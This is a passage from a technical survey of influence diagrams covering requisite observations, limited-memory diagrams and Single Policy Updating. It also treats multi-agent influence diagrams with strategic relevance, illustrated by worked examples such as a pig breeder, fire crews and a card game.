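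Shachter's earlier method, published in 1990, took time proportional to the number of decisions multiplied by the size of the graph. Decision Bayes-Ball needs only one pass, however many decisions there are. One pass is enough because a decision-maker who forgets nothing knows less at each earlier decision, so moving back never invalidates a mark and the ball can resume where it stopped. The algorithm also handles several utility nodes whose payoffs are added or multiplied.

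Decision Bayes-Ball gives up some accuracy for its speed, as when the researcher learns the true state before acting. The state is then the only requisite observation for the act, and the experiment has no use, so the researcher should choose the cheapest design. Decision Bayes-Ball still sends the ball from the state to the history and marks the history as requisite for the design. Shachter acknowledged this at the end of the paper. If the benefit and cost are added, the history affects how much the researcher can expect to gain but not which design is best.

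The requisite-observation test avoids the mistake if one starts with the last decision and works backwards, removing nonrequisite links along the way. Because the researcher knows the state when acting, the links into that decision from the design, the result and the history are all nonrequisite. Once they are removed, no directed path leads from the design to the benefit, so the only payoff downstream of the design is its cost, which is unrelated to the history. If one tests the history first, though, the nonrequisite link from the design to the act is still there, so the benefit counts as downstream and the history appears requisite.

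### Finding the exact relevant past

Nielsen and Jensen (1999), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, made this weakness their main objection to existing algorithms. They gave a diagram in which Decision Bayes-Ball marks a variable as requisite for the first decision, although the best rule for that decision never depends on it. An older method that eliminates variables one at a time makes the same mistake. Both methods keep everything that affects the maximum expected utility, including payoffs that don't influence the choice.

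Nielsen and Jensen wanted the exact answer partly because they were studying diagrams that leave the order of some decisions open. Such a diagram is unambiguous only if every allowed order leads to the same optimal rules, and checking this requires knowing exactly which observations can affect which rules. They call an observation "required" for D if the optimal rule at D depends on it in at least one model on the graph.

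Their method first finds the payoffs that matter to each decision. A payoff is relevant to D if either of these conditions holds:

- a directed path leads from D to the payoff without using information links;
- the payoff is relevant to a later decision, and D is required there or influences an observation that is required there.

The second condition is easy to overlook, as a simplified version of one of their examples shows. Someone sets an instrument to position 1 or 2, then picks sample 1 or 2, and finally bets on a hidden state that is equally likely to be c₁ or c₂. The instrument reveals the state only if its position matches the sample. A correct bet on c₁ pays 10, a correct bet on c₂ pays 9, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Picking sample 2 earns a bonus of 3. In position 2, the best plan is to pick sample 2, because the informed bet pays 9.5 on average and the bonus brings the total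 to 12.5. In position 1, the best average total is 9.5. If the bonus were on sample 1 instead, position 1 would be better. The bonus therefore determines the best setting, even though the setting affects the bonus only through the later choice of sample.

Nielsen and Jensen then give two conditions under which an observation X is required at a decision D. The first is that X is d-connected to a payoff relevant to D, given what is known at D. The second is that D shares a relevant payoff with a later decision at which X, or something X gives information about, is required. Checking these conditions at one decision may involve checking them at later decisions, but never at earlier ones, so the process ends at the last decision. They prove that an observation is required if and only if it meets at least one of the conditions.

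Shachter (1999), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, agreed that Bayes-Ball was conservative for decisions and gave a stricter method. It starts at the last decision, runs Bayes-Ball from the payoffs downstream of it, and replaces the decision with a chance node whose only parents are the requisite observations. It then repeats this for each earlier decision in turn, working backwards and finding the downstream payoffs again in the changed diagram. Because this takes a separate pass for each decision, the running time is again proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph.

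The reduction can be large. In Shachter's example of three decisions, the final payoff depends only on the last decision and a variable A. The decision-maker knows five things by then, but only A is requisite. If all the variables have two values, the final rule shrinks from 32 cases to 2. The second decision also needs only one of the two things known then. *Dynamic programming in influence diagrams with decision circuits* (Shachter and Bhattacharjya, 2010) uses the same backward search to keep the computations small, and illustrates it with the same example.

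Lauritzen and Nilsson report that, for diagrams with no forgetting, the minimal reduction, obtained by removing nonrequisite links until none remain, omits exactly the links that Nielsen and Jensen's rules and Shachter's stricter algorithm classify as unnecessary.

### Two errors in Nielsen and Jensen's argument

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) raised two objections. One concerns the conditioning set. Nielsen and Jensen check whether X is d-connected to a relevant payoff given everything known at D, which includes X itself. Taken literally, the criterion lets X block all of its own paths. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts students' university grades and sees which high school they attended. The school affects the quality of a student's education and therefore the grade, so it is useful for the prediction, but the literal criterion excludes it. The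 correction is to remove X from the set and add D. Nielsen and Jensen may well have meant this, since the probability they write beside the criterion conditions on D.

The other objection is more serious because changing the conditioning set doesn't answer it. Nielsen and Jensen argue that an observation X is required because the probabilities of the variables in a relevant payoff change with X. This proves that the payoff depends on X, but not that the best choice does. The doctor whose faulty kits give random results is a counterexample to that inference, since learning about the batch is informative but the doctor can never do better than follow the test. Nielsen and Jensen work out particular models in which an observation changes the choice, but their general argument doesn't prove that every graph has such a model. Everitt and colleagues supplied that proof for a single decision.

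Despite both objections, it is safe to discard an observation that the requisite-observation test rules out, because the proof of soundness above doesn't use Nielsen and Jensen's theorem. In 1999 it was still unproved whether a better test could rule out more observations from the graph alone.

### Ranking observations without numbers

After ruling out the useless observations, an analyst may still have more left than they can investigate. In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, Poh and Horvitz (1996) showed that the graph can sometimes rank two variables by the value of observing them. If neither X nor Y is a descendant of the decision, and X d-separates Y from the payoff, then perfect information about X is worth at least as much as perfect information about Y.

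The reason is that a person who knows X can choose the best action for each value x. A person who knows only Y has to choose one action for all the values of X that are possible given y. For every y,

max over d of Σ P(x | y) u(d, x) ≤ Σ P(x | y) max over d of u(d, x),

where both sums run over x. Averaging over y gives the result. Poh and Horvitz measure value as the most a person would pay, but the ranking also holds for differences in expected utility, so here the two measures can't disagree.

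In the chain H → T → R, the disease H separates the test result T from the payoff, and T separates the printed copy R from it. For a doctor with no other information, knowing H is therefore worth at least as much as knowing T, which is worth at least as much as knowing R. With a printer that garbles one result in ten, the three values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.24. The same ranking would hold for any other disease, test or printer.

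The ranking can save work even when the analyst calculates some values. If T is worth 0.3, no copy of it can be worth more. If one source is at least as valuable as another and costs less, the analyst should look into it first.

The comparison excludes variables that the decision affects, such as a patient's recovery. To include them, Poh and Horvitz rewrite the diagram in a form that Howard introduced. Recovery becomes a fixed function of the treatment and a new variable that describes how this patient would respond to each option. The treatment doesn't affect the new variable, so one can ask how much it would be worth to know that variable before choosing a treatment.

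Distance from the payoff alone is not enough to rank variables in a general graph, and d-separation often leaves pairs unranked. In Poh and Horvitz's example with seven chance variables, their procedure ranks four of the 21 pairs, and two more rankings follow from these, leaving 15 pairs unranked. D-separation also cannot rank two copies of the same test result from different printers, because neither copy separates the other from the payoff. Which copy is worth more depends on how often each printer makes mistakes.

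## Which observations matter when memory is limited (1999–2001)

The pig breeder described earlier remembered every test and treatment. Someone with hundreds of pigs may not keep such records, and people who share a task often can't tell each other everything they know. Lauritzen and Nilsson developed limited-memory influence diagrams for these cases, in a 1999 research report and a 2001 article. In these diagrams, the links into a decision show exactly what the decision-maker knows at that point. An earlier observation counts as remembered only if it has its own link to the later decision. An ordinary diagram with no forgetting is the special case in which all these links are present.

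### A breeder without records

The breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. One pig in ten is ill in the first month. After that, the chance of illness depends on the pig's health and treatment the month before:

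| Health this month | Chance of illness next month, untreated | Chance of illness next month, treated |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ill | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Without records, the breeder knows only the month and the current test result, and can use one of four non-random rules each month: never treat, always treat, follow the test, or do the opposite. Over three months, that gives 4³ = 64 policies. With full records, the three monthly rules cover 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 cases, which gives 2⁴² policies, or more than four trillion. Yet the records add very little value here, since the best policy brings in an average of 729 kroner with them and 727 without them.

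Without records, the best rule for one month can depend on the rule for another. Suppose the breeder follows the test in month three. An injection in month two is then worth its price only if the pig is ill with a probability above about 0.64. If the breeder treats no pigs in month one, 27% are ill in month two, and a positive test raises the probability to 0.75, so it is best to follow the test. If the breeder treats every pig in month one, only 14% are ill in month two, and a positive test raises the probability to 0.57, so it is best to treat none. A breeder with full records would see whether this pig had been treated, so the best decision in month two would not depend on the rule used in month one.

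### Improving one rule at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson's method, Single Policy Updating, changes one decision rule at a time and keeps the others fixed:

1. Give every decision a starting rule, usually the uniform one, which picks each option with equal probability.
2. Choose a decision D and set its current rule aside.
3. For each possible observation at D, calculate the expected total payoff of every option under the other rules, and choose the best option.
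4. Put the new rule in place and move to another decision.
5. Stop when a full round of updates brings no improvement.

In symbols, the new rule at D is the π_D that maximises EU(π_D, current rules at the other decisions). For the breeder without records, updating the months from last to first gives:

| Update | New rule | Expected income |
|---|---|---|
| none | treat at random every month | 644 |
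| month three | follow the test | 667 |
| month two | follow the test | 690 |
| month one | never treat | 727 |

A second round changes nothing, and a check of all 64 policies confirms that 727 is the best possible.

An update can never lower the expected payoff, and there are only finitely many non-random policies, so the method always stops. But it stops at any policy that can't be improved by changing a single rule, even if changing several together would improve it. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, give an example with three fire crews. Sending a crew costs 1, and putting out the fire is worth 3.5 but takes all three crews, so sending all three is worth 0.5. If none are going, sending one only adds a cost, so the method stops there with a payoff of 0.

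Starting from random rules doesn't help. When the method updates the first crew's rule, the other two crews both go with probability 1/4, so sending the first crew gains 3.5/4 = 0.875 and costs 1. The best rule is therefore to keep it at the station, which makes sending either of the others pointless too. If success were worth more than 4, the same procedure would send all three crews.

Mauá and colleagues also tested the method on randomly generated chains of decisions. In most cases it came within 10% of the best expected utility, but in some it fell as much as 70% below it.

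### How hard the general problem is

Removing links makes the rules smaller, but working backwards from the last decision may then fail, so the smaller problem may be harder to solve. Mauá and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a limited-memory diagram has a policy worth more than a given amount, so an algorithm that did this quickly in every case could also solve a large class of difficult search problems quickly. Their proof uses one of these problems, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

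The result holds even for very simple diagrams, with no loops when arrow directions are ignored and at most three values per variable. The difficulty comes from searching through all the policies, since the expected utility of any one policy is easy to calculate in these diagrams.

The 2011 version of their paper illustrates such a graph with a game. Players each take one turn, adding a ball to an urn or removing one, without seeing the urn or knowing what the others did. Trying to remove a ball from an empty urn puts two in, and adding a ball to an urn that holds two has no effect. The players win if the urn ends up empty. Each player has only two options, but n players have 2ⁿ policies between them, and the general problem on this graph, with arbitrary probabilities, is NP-hard.

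Approximation does not help much in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below 1 − 2^(−θ), where θ is the number of probabilities and payoffs in the model, and for a large model this is close to no guarantee. However, the proof relies on variables with many values. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*, show that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the best value if both the number of values per variable and the treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from a tree, are bounded.

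Many problems are also easier than the worst case. The exact algorithm of Mauá and colleagues builds policies piece by piece and drops any partial policy that another is sure to match or beat. It solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013) uses a different exact method, which merges histories that the decision-maker can't tell apart. In its example, a robot finds its way through a maze using its current sensor readings but not its past ones.

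### Diagrams that one pass can solve

The graph can show that a problem is free of these difficulties. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a decision D extremal if

(utilities that are descendants of D) ⊥ (all other decisions and their observations) | {D} ∪ (observations of D).

If a decision D is extremal, then once D and its observations are known, the other decisions and their observations give no further information about any payoff that D can affect. D therefore has a rule that is best whatever rules are used elsewhere, and a single update finds it if the other rules are uniform. If another decision always takes the same option, some observations at D may never occur, so the update could pick any option for them. The resulting rule could be bad once the other decision changes. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that earlier theorems by Zhang, Qi and Poole are inaccurate for this reason.

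The breeder without records has no extremal decision. In month three, for instance, the pig's health still depends on the treatment in month two, and one imperfect test doesn't reveal whether the pig is ill. Following the test in month three is best whatever the breeder did before, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. If the test caught 70% of ill pigs instead of 80%, a breeder who never treated in the first two months should treat every pig in month three, while one who always treated should still follow the test.

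After finding the best rule for an extremal decision, one can replace the decision with a chance node that follows this rule, then look for an extremal decision in the new diagram. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a diagram soluble if repeating these steps can replace every decision. For a soluble diagram, Single Policy Updating finds an optimal policy in one pass, starting from uniform rules and updating each decision's rule just before replacing the decision.

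van Merwijk and colleagues define solubility with policy nodes, the extra parents that stand for decision rules. Let Πⱼ be the policy node attached to Dⱼ. A diagram is soluble if its decisions have an order D₁, …, Dₖ such that, for every i,

{Πⱼ : j < i} ⊥ (utilities that are descendants of Dᵢ) | {Dᵢ} ∪ (observations of Dᵢ).

In words, someone who knows what Dᵢ's decision-maker knows, and which option they choose, learns nothing more about the relevant payoffs from the rules used earlier. The version with policy nodes accepts every diagram that is soluble by the first version and slightly more, though the two are usually treated as the same definition. Suppose two doctors treat different complaints of the same patient. One sees a blood test and the other a scan, and the success of each treatment depends on both results. Neither decision is extremal, because each doctor could learn something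 from the other's observation. But neither needs to know the other's rule, which affects only the other treatment, and the policy nodes are d-separated as required.

Diagrams with no forgetting are always soluble, because every earlier decision Dⱼ and everything observed at Dⱼ are known at each decision Dᵢ. A path from Πⱼ first enters Dⱼ. It is blocked there if it continues along an arrow out of Dⱼ, or at an observation made at Dⱼ if it turns back to one, since both are known. For such diagrams, Madsen and Nilsson (2001), in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, note that the uniform rules at earlier decisions do not affect which rule is best at the decision being updated.

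The converse is false, because a decision-maker can forget information that it doesn't need. If each player in the urn game sees how many balls the urn holds, then how they got there is irrelevant to the player's decision. The diagram is therefore soluble, although no player knows any earlier choice or state of the urn. When the players couldn't see the number of balls, the game had the graph for which the general problem is NP-hard.

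Extra information can therefore make a problem easier to solve, and the easier version can be used to check a policy that may not be the best. Lauritzen and Nilsson let the breeder also see last month's test, treatment and true state of health. This version is unrealistic but can be solved, and its best policy earns 732 kroner. Extra information can't lower the best possible income, so no policy for the original problem earns more than 732 kroner, and the policy that earns 727 is at most 5 kroner below the best.

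### The minimal reduction

The requisite-observation test also works on limited-memory diagrams, whether or not they are soluble. Using it to remove nonrequisite links one after another until none remain gives the diagram's minimal reduction.

The best attainable utility stays the same after each removal of a nonrequisite link. If observation X is nonrequisite for D, then whatever the other rules are, some best rule at D ignores X. The rule at D in any optimal policy can therefore be replaced with that one without loss, and the replacement is still available after the link from X to D is removed. Removing the link also creates no new policies, because any rule that doesn't use X was available before.

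A nonrequisite link stays nonrequisite when one removes other nonrequisite links, for two reasons. First, if each of two observations is d-separated from the payoffs given the other, the pair is d-separated from them too. Independence in a particular model can lack this property. For example, the doctor could do without either the test result or its exact copy, but not without both. Second, removing links never opens a path between other variables.

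This is also why the minimal reduction is unique. If two analysts remove different links first, each can then remove the link the other removed, which gives them the same diagram. The same argument applies wherever their later choices differ, so they must finish with the same set of links.

A requisite link, by contrast, can become nonrequisite, as the history did for the researcher's choice of design once the links into the final act were gone. Removing a link can also do this by cutting a path along which an observation gave information about a payoff. In a soluble diagram, one pass from the last decision in the order to the first is enough, because removing links at earlier decisions never makes a link kept at a later one nonrequisite. In another order, some links may have to be tested again.

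Reduction keeps a soluble diagram soluble, and it can make an insoluble one soluble. In the version where the breeder sees last month's true state of health, suppose the first month's test result is available in month three but not in month two. The diagram is then insoluble, because that result could influence the third treatment, and through it a payoff that the second treatment also affects. But the result is nonrequisite in month three, so reduction removes its link to the third treatment, which makes the diagram soluble.

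### An example with four decisions

Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, apply this to a problem with four decisions and no forgetting. The decision maker also observes a chance variable, C, before making the last decision.

| Decision | Sees at first | Sees after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | nothing | nothing |
| D₂ | D₁ | D₁ |
| D₃ | D₁, D₂ | D₂ |
| D₄ | D₁, D₂, D₃, C | D₂, C |

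The test starts with D₄, which has two utility nodes downstream. D₄, D₂ and C d-separate D₁ and D₃ from both, so the links D₁ → D₄ and D₃ → D₄ can be removed. Only one utility node is then downstream of D₃, and D₂ and D₃ d-separate D₁ from it, so D₁ → D₃ can also be removed. The observation of D₁ is still needed for D₂, and D₁ has no observations to remove.

If one tested D₃ first, D₁ would appear requisite, because the link D₃ → D₄ would still be there.

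If every variable has two values, the rule at D₄ shrinks from 16 cases to 4, and the calculations that find the rules become smaller too. Nilsson and Lauritzen first join any two variables that have a common child and drop the arrowheads. They then add links until every loop of four or more variables has a link between two variables that aren't next to each other in the loop. A clique is a group of variables that are all joined to one another and that can't be extended by adding another variable. Each clique has a table with an entry for every combination of its variables' values. The algorithm passes summaries between overlapping tables instead of building one table for the whole problem.

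The largest clique has six variables when an older method solves the original diagram, and four when Single Policy Updating solves the reduced one. This shrinks the largest table from 64 entries to 16 if each variable has two values, and from a million to 10,000 if each has ten. The time and memory needed depend mainly on the size of the largest table, so shrinking it matters more than reducing the number of tables.

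Removing links accounts for only part of this saving. The older method must also process variables in an order that respects when the decision-maker learns them, which can force it to build larger tables. Single Policy Updating handles one decision at a time and can use whatever order keeps the tables small, but it usually has to pass more summaries between tables. Some of these summaries can't affect the current decision, and leaving them out reduces the number from 20 to 10 in another of Nilsson and Lauritzen's examples.

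## Which other decisions a player must know in a game (2001–2003)

All the decisions in a limited-memory diagram serve the same payoffs, even when different people make them. In a game, each player has their own payoffs, and one player's best choice may depend on how the others will choose. Shachter mentioned diagrams with several agents in 1986, but the idea then went undeveloped for some time. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to games and gave a graphical test for which of the other decision rules a player must know before choosing their own.

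### Alice, Bob and the tree

In Koller and Milch's first example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her with a view of the ocean. A tree in Bob's yard blocks the view, so she considers poisoning the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay a tree doctor to make it less likely to die over the winter. Alice has to decide about the patio before then, knowing whether a doctor has come but not how healthy the tree is.

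A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is an influence diagram in which each decision and utility node belongs to one of the players. Here Alice owns the decisions Poison and Patio, and Bob owns Doctor. The arrows Poison → Sick → Dead and Doctor → Dead describe what happens to the tree. The information links are Sick → Doctor, Doctor → Patio, and Poison → Patio, the last because Alice remembers what she did. Both players' payoffs depend on whether the tree dies. Alice's also depends on the patio, and Bob's also depends on the doctor's fee.

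A policy profile π gives every player a policy. It fixes the probabilities of all the nodes, just as a single policy does in an ordinary diagram, and each player then adds up only their own payoffs:

EUᵢ(π) = Σ E[U | π], summed over the utility nodes U of player i.

Such a game is usually drawn as a tree that branches at every move, with extra markings for the positions a player can't tell apart. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) compares this tree with a MAID for a hiring game. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a hiring algorithm that sees only the degree decides whether to offer a job. The tree has four nodes for the algorithm's decision, while the MAID has one. The MAID also shows directly, by a missing arrow, that the algorithm doesn't see the worker's temperament.

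Koller and Milch concede that a naive MAID can also be exponentially larger than the game tree when the available moves depend on earlier ones. According to Hammond and colleagues, storing each node's probabilities as a small tree instead of a table removes this disadvantage. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out another limitation in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, which is that MAIDs can't in general represent players who disagree about which game they are playing.

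### Nash equilibrium

With several players there is usually no policy profile that is best for everyone. Koller and Milch instead look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative policy π̂ᵢ,

EUᵢ(π) ≥ EUᵢ(π with player i's policy replaced by π̂ᵢ).

Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise over complete plans. In a MAID, a policy randomises separately at each decision, so a game with a forgetful player can lack an equilibrium. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, when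 he no longer remembers it, and he loses if his two answers disagree. Alice can exploit Bob if he always gives the same answer, but if he randomises, he will sometimes contradict himself. No pair of policies is therefore an equilibrium. Koller and Milch avoid this problem by assuming perfect recall when they compute equilibria.

### When one decision relies on another

In an equilibrium, every rule has to be best given all the others, but the players don't always have to choose their rules together. Bob doesn't need to know how likely Alice is to poison his tree, because poison can kill the tree only by making it sick, and he can see whether it is sick. Alice does need to know what Bob will do about a sick tree, because a doctor who saves it would make the poison useless.

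Koller and Milch say that a decision D strategically relies on another decision D′, or that D′ is strategically relevant to D, if changing the rule at D′ can change which rule is optimal at D. Under their 2001 definition, this holds when there are two policy profiles, π and π′, that differ only at D′, and a rule for D that is optimal under π but not under π′.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Suppose Alice never poisons the tree and it never gets sick for any other reason. Then a rule that has Bob ignore a sick tree is optimal, because the tree is never sick. If Alice starts using poison, the rule becomes bad, so by this definition Bob's decision relies on hers. Yet he could have chosen a rule that was right in both cases without knowing her plans. Lauritzen and Nilsson avoided the same difficulty by starting from uniform rules.

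The journal version, Koller and Milch (2003), added a condition for such cases. D relies on D′ only if no rule that is optimal under π′ agrees with the original rule at every observation that can occur under π. In other words, it must be impossible to make the original rule optimal under π′ by changing only what it prescribes for observations that cannot occur under π. Hammond and colleagues and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) both print "can occur under π′" instead. That version would have no effect, because two rules that agree at every observation possible under π′ give the same expected utility under π′.

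### From the best choice to a graphical test

The test follows from the formula for an optimal rule. Fix every rule except the one at D. A player who has seen the observations o should choose the option d that maximises

Σ_U Σ_v U(v) P(v | d, o).

Here U runs over the player's own utility nodes downstream of D, and v runs over the possible values of U's parents. Koller and Milch prove that a rule is optimal exactly when it chooses only maximising options at every o that has positive probability.

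The payoffs U(v) are part of the game, so the rule at D′ can affect the choice only through the probabilities P(v | d, o). Since a decision rule is a kind of probability table, the added-parent test of Geiger and colleagues can show whether it matters. One attaches a policy node Π′ to D′ and looks for an active path from it to the payoffs. D′ is s-reachable from D unless

Π′ ⊥ (utilities of D's player that are descendants of D) | {D} ∪ (observations of D).

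Koller and Milch end the path at a utility node's parents instead of at the node itself. The result is the same, since an active path can reach a utility node only through a parent whose value the player doesn't already know.

Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound and complete. If D′ is not s-reachable from D, D doesn't rely on D′ in any model on the graph, because the probabilities in the formula stay the same whatever the rule at D′. If D′ is s-reachable, D relies on D′ in at least one such model. They prove the second result by choosing probabilities and payoffs that make the dependence appear, using the completeness proof for d-separation.

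As with d-separation, completeness doesn't mean that every model has the dependence. In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect gets a shorter prison sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both sentences depend on both choices, so each decision is s-reachable from the other, but neither suspect needs to know the other's plan. Different prison sentences on the same graph could make each suspect want to match the other's choice, and a test that uses only the arrows can't distinguish the two games.

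The definition compares decisions two at a time, but Koller and Milch prove that several rules can't matter jointly to D if none matters alone. If one changes the rules one at a time, the optimal rule at D stays optimal after each change, because relevance covers every possible profile of the remaining rules.

### The relevance graph

The results of all these tests can be shown in a second graph, the relevance graph, whose only nodes are the decisions. Papers differ on which way its arrows point. In their 2001 paper, Koller and Milch drew an arrow from D to D′ when D relies on D′. They reversed the direction in 2003 to make the role of parents more like their role in a Bayesian network, as Milch and Koller (2008) explain in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*. Hammond and colleagues returned to the older direction in 2021. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* uses the newer one,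 as does *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which draws relevance graphs for different ways of coordinating learning agents. From here on, an arrow D′ → D means that D relies on D′, so whoever makes decision D must know the rule for D′.

The tree example has three such arrows: Doctor → Poison, Patio → Poison and Doctor → Patio. The last is the least obvious, because Alice sees whether the doctor came. A visit suggests that the tree is sick and may die, but how strongly it suggests this depends on Bob's rule. If he calls the doctor only for a sick tree, the visit proves that the tree is sick. If he calls one every autumn, it proves nothing. In the diagram, the active path is

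Π(Doctor) → Doctor ← Sick → Dead → Alice's payoff,

which is open because Alice observes the collider at Doctor.

No arrow enters Doctor, so Bob's best rule can be found first, then Alice's rule for the patio, then her rule for the poison. Koller and Milch's method for computing equilibria uses such orderings.

Relevance often runs in only one direction, even though d-separation is symmetric, because the two tests for a pair of decisions can involve different payoffs and different information. Given what Bob knows, the observed node Sick blocks the path from Π(Poison) to his payoff, so Doctor does not rely on Poison. Given what Alice knows at the start, nothing blocks the path to her payoff through Π(Doctor) → Doctor → Dead, so Poison does rely on Doctor.

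When one agent makes all the decisions, a relevance graph without cycles is equivalent to solubility as van Merwijk and colleagues define it. Both mean that the decisions can be ordered so that none relies on an earlier one. Benthall and Lujan (2026) give a simple example from economics in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, where a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. In the second period the consumer sees how much money is left, so the rule that governed spending in the first period no longer matters. The first choice does rely on the second, because the value of saving depends on how the savings will be spent.

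### Five games with two decisions

Koller and Milch illustrate the range of possibilities with five small games. Each has one decision per player.

| Game | Set-up | First player needs the second's rule | Second player needs the first's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | The second player sees the first choice, and both payoffs depend on both choices | yes | no |
| "Perfect enough" information | The second player sees only a chance event that the first choice influences, and the payoffs depend on that event and the second choice | yes | no |
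| Simultaneous moves, mutual effects | Neither player sees the other's choice, and both payoffs depend on both choices | yes | yes |
| Simultaneous moves, one-way effect | Neither player sees the other's choice, and only the second player's payoff depends on both | no | yes |
| Card game | The first player sees a card, the second sees only the first player's bet, and both payoffs depend on the card and both bets | yes | yes |

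Hammond and colleagues' taxi game has perfect information. Two taxis choose in turn between waiting at an expensive hotel and waiting at a cheap one next door. If the first is already at the expensive hotel, the second earns 3 at the cheap one and 2 at the expensive one. The second taxi can choose from these payoffs without knowing the rule the first used to make its decision. The first taxi does need to know the second's rule. For example, if the second always goes to the expensive hotel, the first should choose the cheap one.

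Bob is in a similar position to the second player in the "perfect enough" game. He doesn't see the poisoning, but he can learn everything about it that matters to his payoff from the state of the tree.

The two simultaneous games show that the order of moves alone doesn't determine which other decisions a player must know. Neither player sees anything in either game, yet the relevance graph has a cycle in one and a single arrow in the other. If the first player's payoff doesn't depend on the second player's choice, the first player can choose without considering it.

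### What a bet proves

The card game shows that a player who sees an action may still need to know the rule behind it. Suppose the card is high or low with equal probability. If the first player doesn't bet, no money changes hands. If only the first player bets, the second pays 1. If both bet, the second player pays 2 when the card is high and receives 2 when it is low.

After seeing a bet, the second player faces these prospects:

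| First player's rule | Chance that the card is high | Second player's average if betting | Second player's average if not betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet only on a high card | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bet on every high card and a third of low ones | 0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| Always bet | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

If the first player bets only on high cards, a bet means the card is high, and the second player should stay out. If the first player always bets, the same bet gives no information about the card, and the second player should bet too. In the diagram, observing the first bet opens the collider at that node, so the path Π₁ → first bet ← card → second player's payoff is active, where Π₁ is the first player's policy node.

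The first player's decision relies in turn on the second's, so the relevance graph has a cycle, and with these payoffs neither rule can be settled before the other. The first player gains by betting on low cards if the second never bets, but loses by doing so if the second always bets. In equilibrium, the first player bets on every high card and a third of the low ones, and the second bets in response to a third of the first player's bets. A bet on a low card then wins 1 two times in three and loses 2 one time in three, so it averages zero, the same as not betting.

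The hiring game has the same structure. In the version in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, the firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose a quarter of workers are hard-working. If only the hard workers go to university, the firm should hire applicants with a degree, since it gains 3 by hiring one and loses 1 by rejecting one. If everyone goes, the firm should reject all applicants, since it loses 0.75 on average by hiring one and only 0.25 by rejecting one.

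Here the degree doesn't directly affect the firm's payoff. The firm needs to know the workers' rule only because it uses the degree as evidence of temperament. That evidence becomes unreliable if the firm hires everyone with a degree, because lazy workers will then get degrees too. A job raises a worker's payoff by 5, while getting a degree lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 2.

### Facts to see and rules to know

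The requisite-observation test identifies the facts a player must see, and s-reachability identifies the rules a player must know. Both check for an active path to the same payoffs. The requisite-observation test starts the path at an observation X and conditions on D and the other observations, while s-reachability starts it at the rule's policy node and conditions on D and all the observations.

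A player never observes a policy node, so s-reachability is the requisite-observation test applied to a variable the player doesn't yet see. The test imagines a link from the policy node to D and checks whether that link would be requisite. Hammond and colleagues describe the criterion this way, as a check on whether knowing the other decision rule could have positive value of information.

The two tests can still give different answers about the same action. The second taxi needs to see where the first taxi is but doesn't need to know its decision rule. In a simultaneous game, a player may need to know another player's rule even though they can't see that player's action. The second card player needs to see the first player's bet and know the rule behind it.

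A player who observes more may no longer need to know another player's decision rule. If the second card player could also see the card, that observation would block the path from the first player's policy node to the payoff. The second player's best reply to a bet would then be to bet on a low card and stay out on a high one, whatever rule the first player followed. A player who can ignore an observed action can also ignore the rule behind it, because the policy node is connected to the rest of the diagram only through that action.

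### Independence without a direction

Before Koller and Milch, La Mura (2013) looked for independent parts of a game in a graph. The paper, *Game Networks*, was first presented in 2000 and used a graph with two kinds of link. Directed links show what each choice or chance event depends on, and undirected links show which variables interact in a player's utility.

To define independence in utility, La Mura takes a reference value for each variable and asks by what factor utility changes when a group of variables A moves away from its reference values. If this factor depends on the variables in C but not on those in B, then A is utility-independent of B given C. A and B are strategically independent given C if they are independent given C in both probability and utility. The equations for an equilibrium then split into separate systems for A and B, which are easier to solve.

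La Mura's example has the same flow of information as the card game. A player who is either strong or weak orders beer or quiche in a pub, and a bully who sees only the order decides whether to start a fight. The first player's preference between beer and quiche doesn't depend on whether they fight, and the bully cares about the other's strength only if they fight. La Mura's network records these independences, so it needs only 8 numbers for the payoffs, while a game tree needs 16.

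Koller and Milch object that strategic independence is symmetric. If A is independent of B, then B is independent of A, so two decisions are either independent or dependent on each other. The taxis' decisions are not independent, because each taxi's earnings depend on where both wait. The relevance graph shows that the first taxi relies on the second but not the reverse, so one can work out the second taxi's rule and then use it to find the first's.

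## Solving games in parts and ignoring useless observations (2001–2008)

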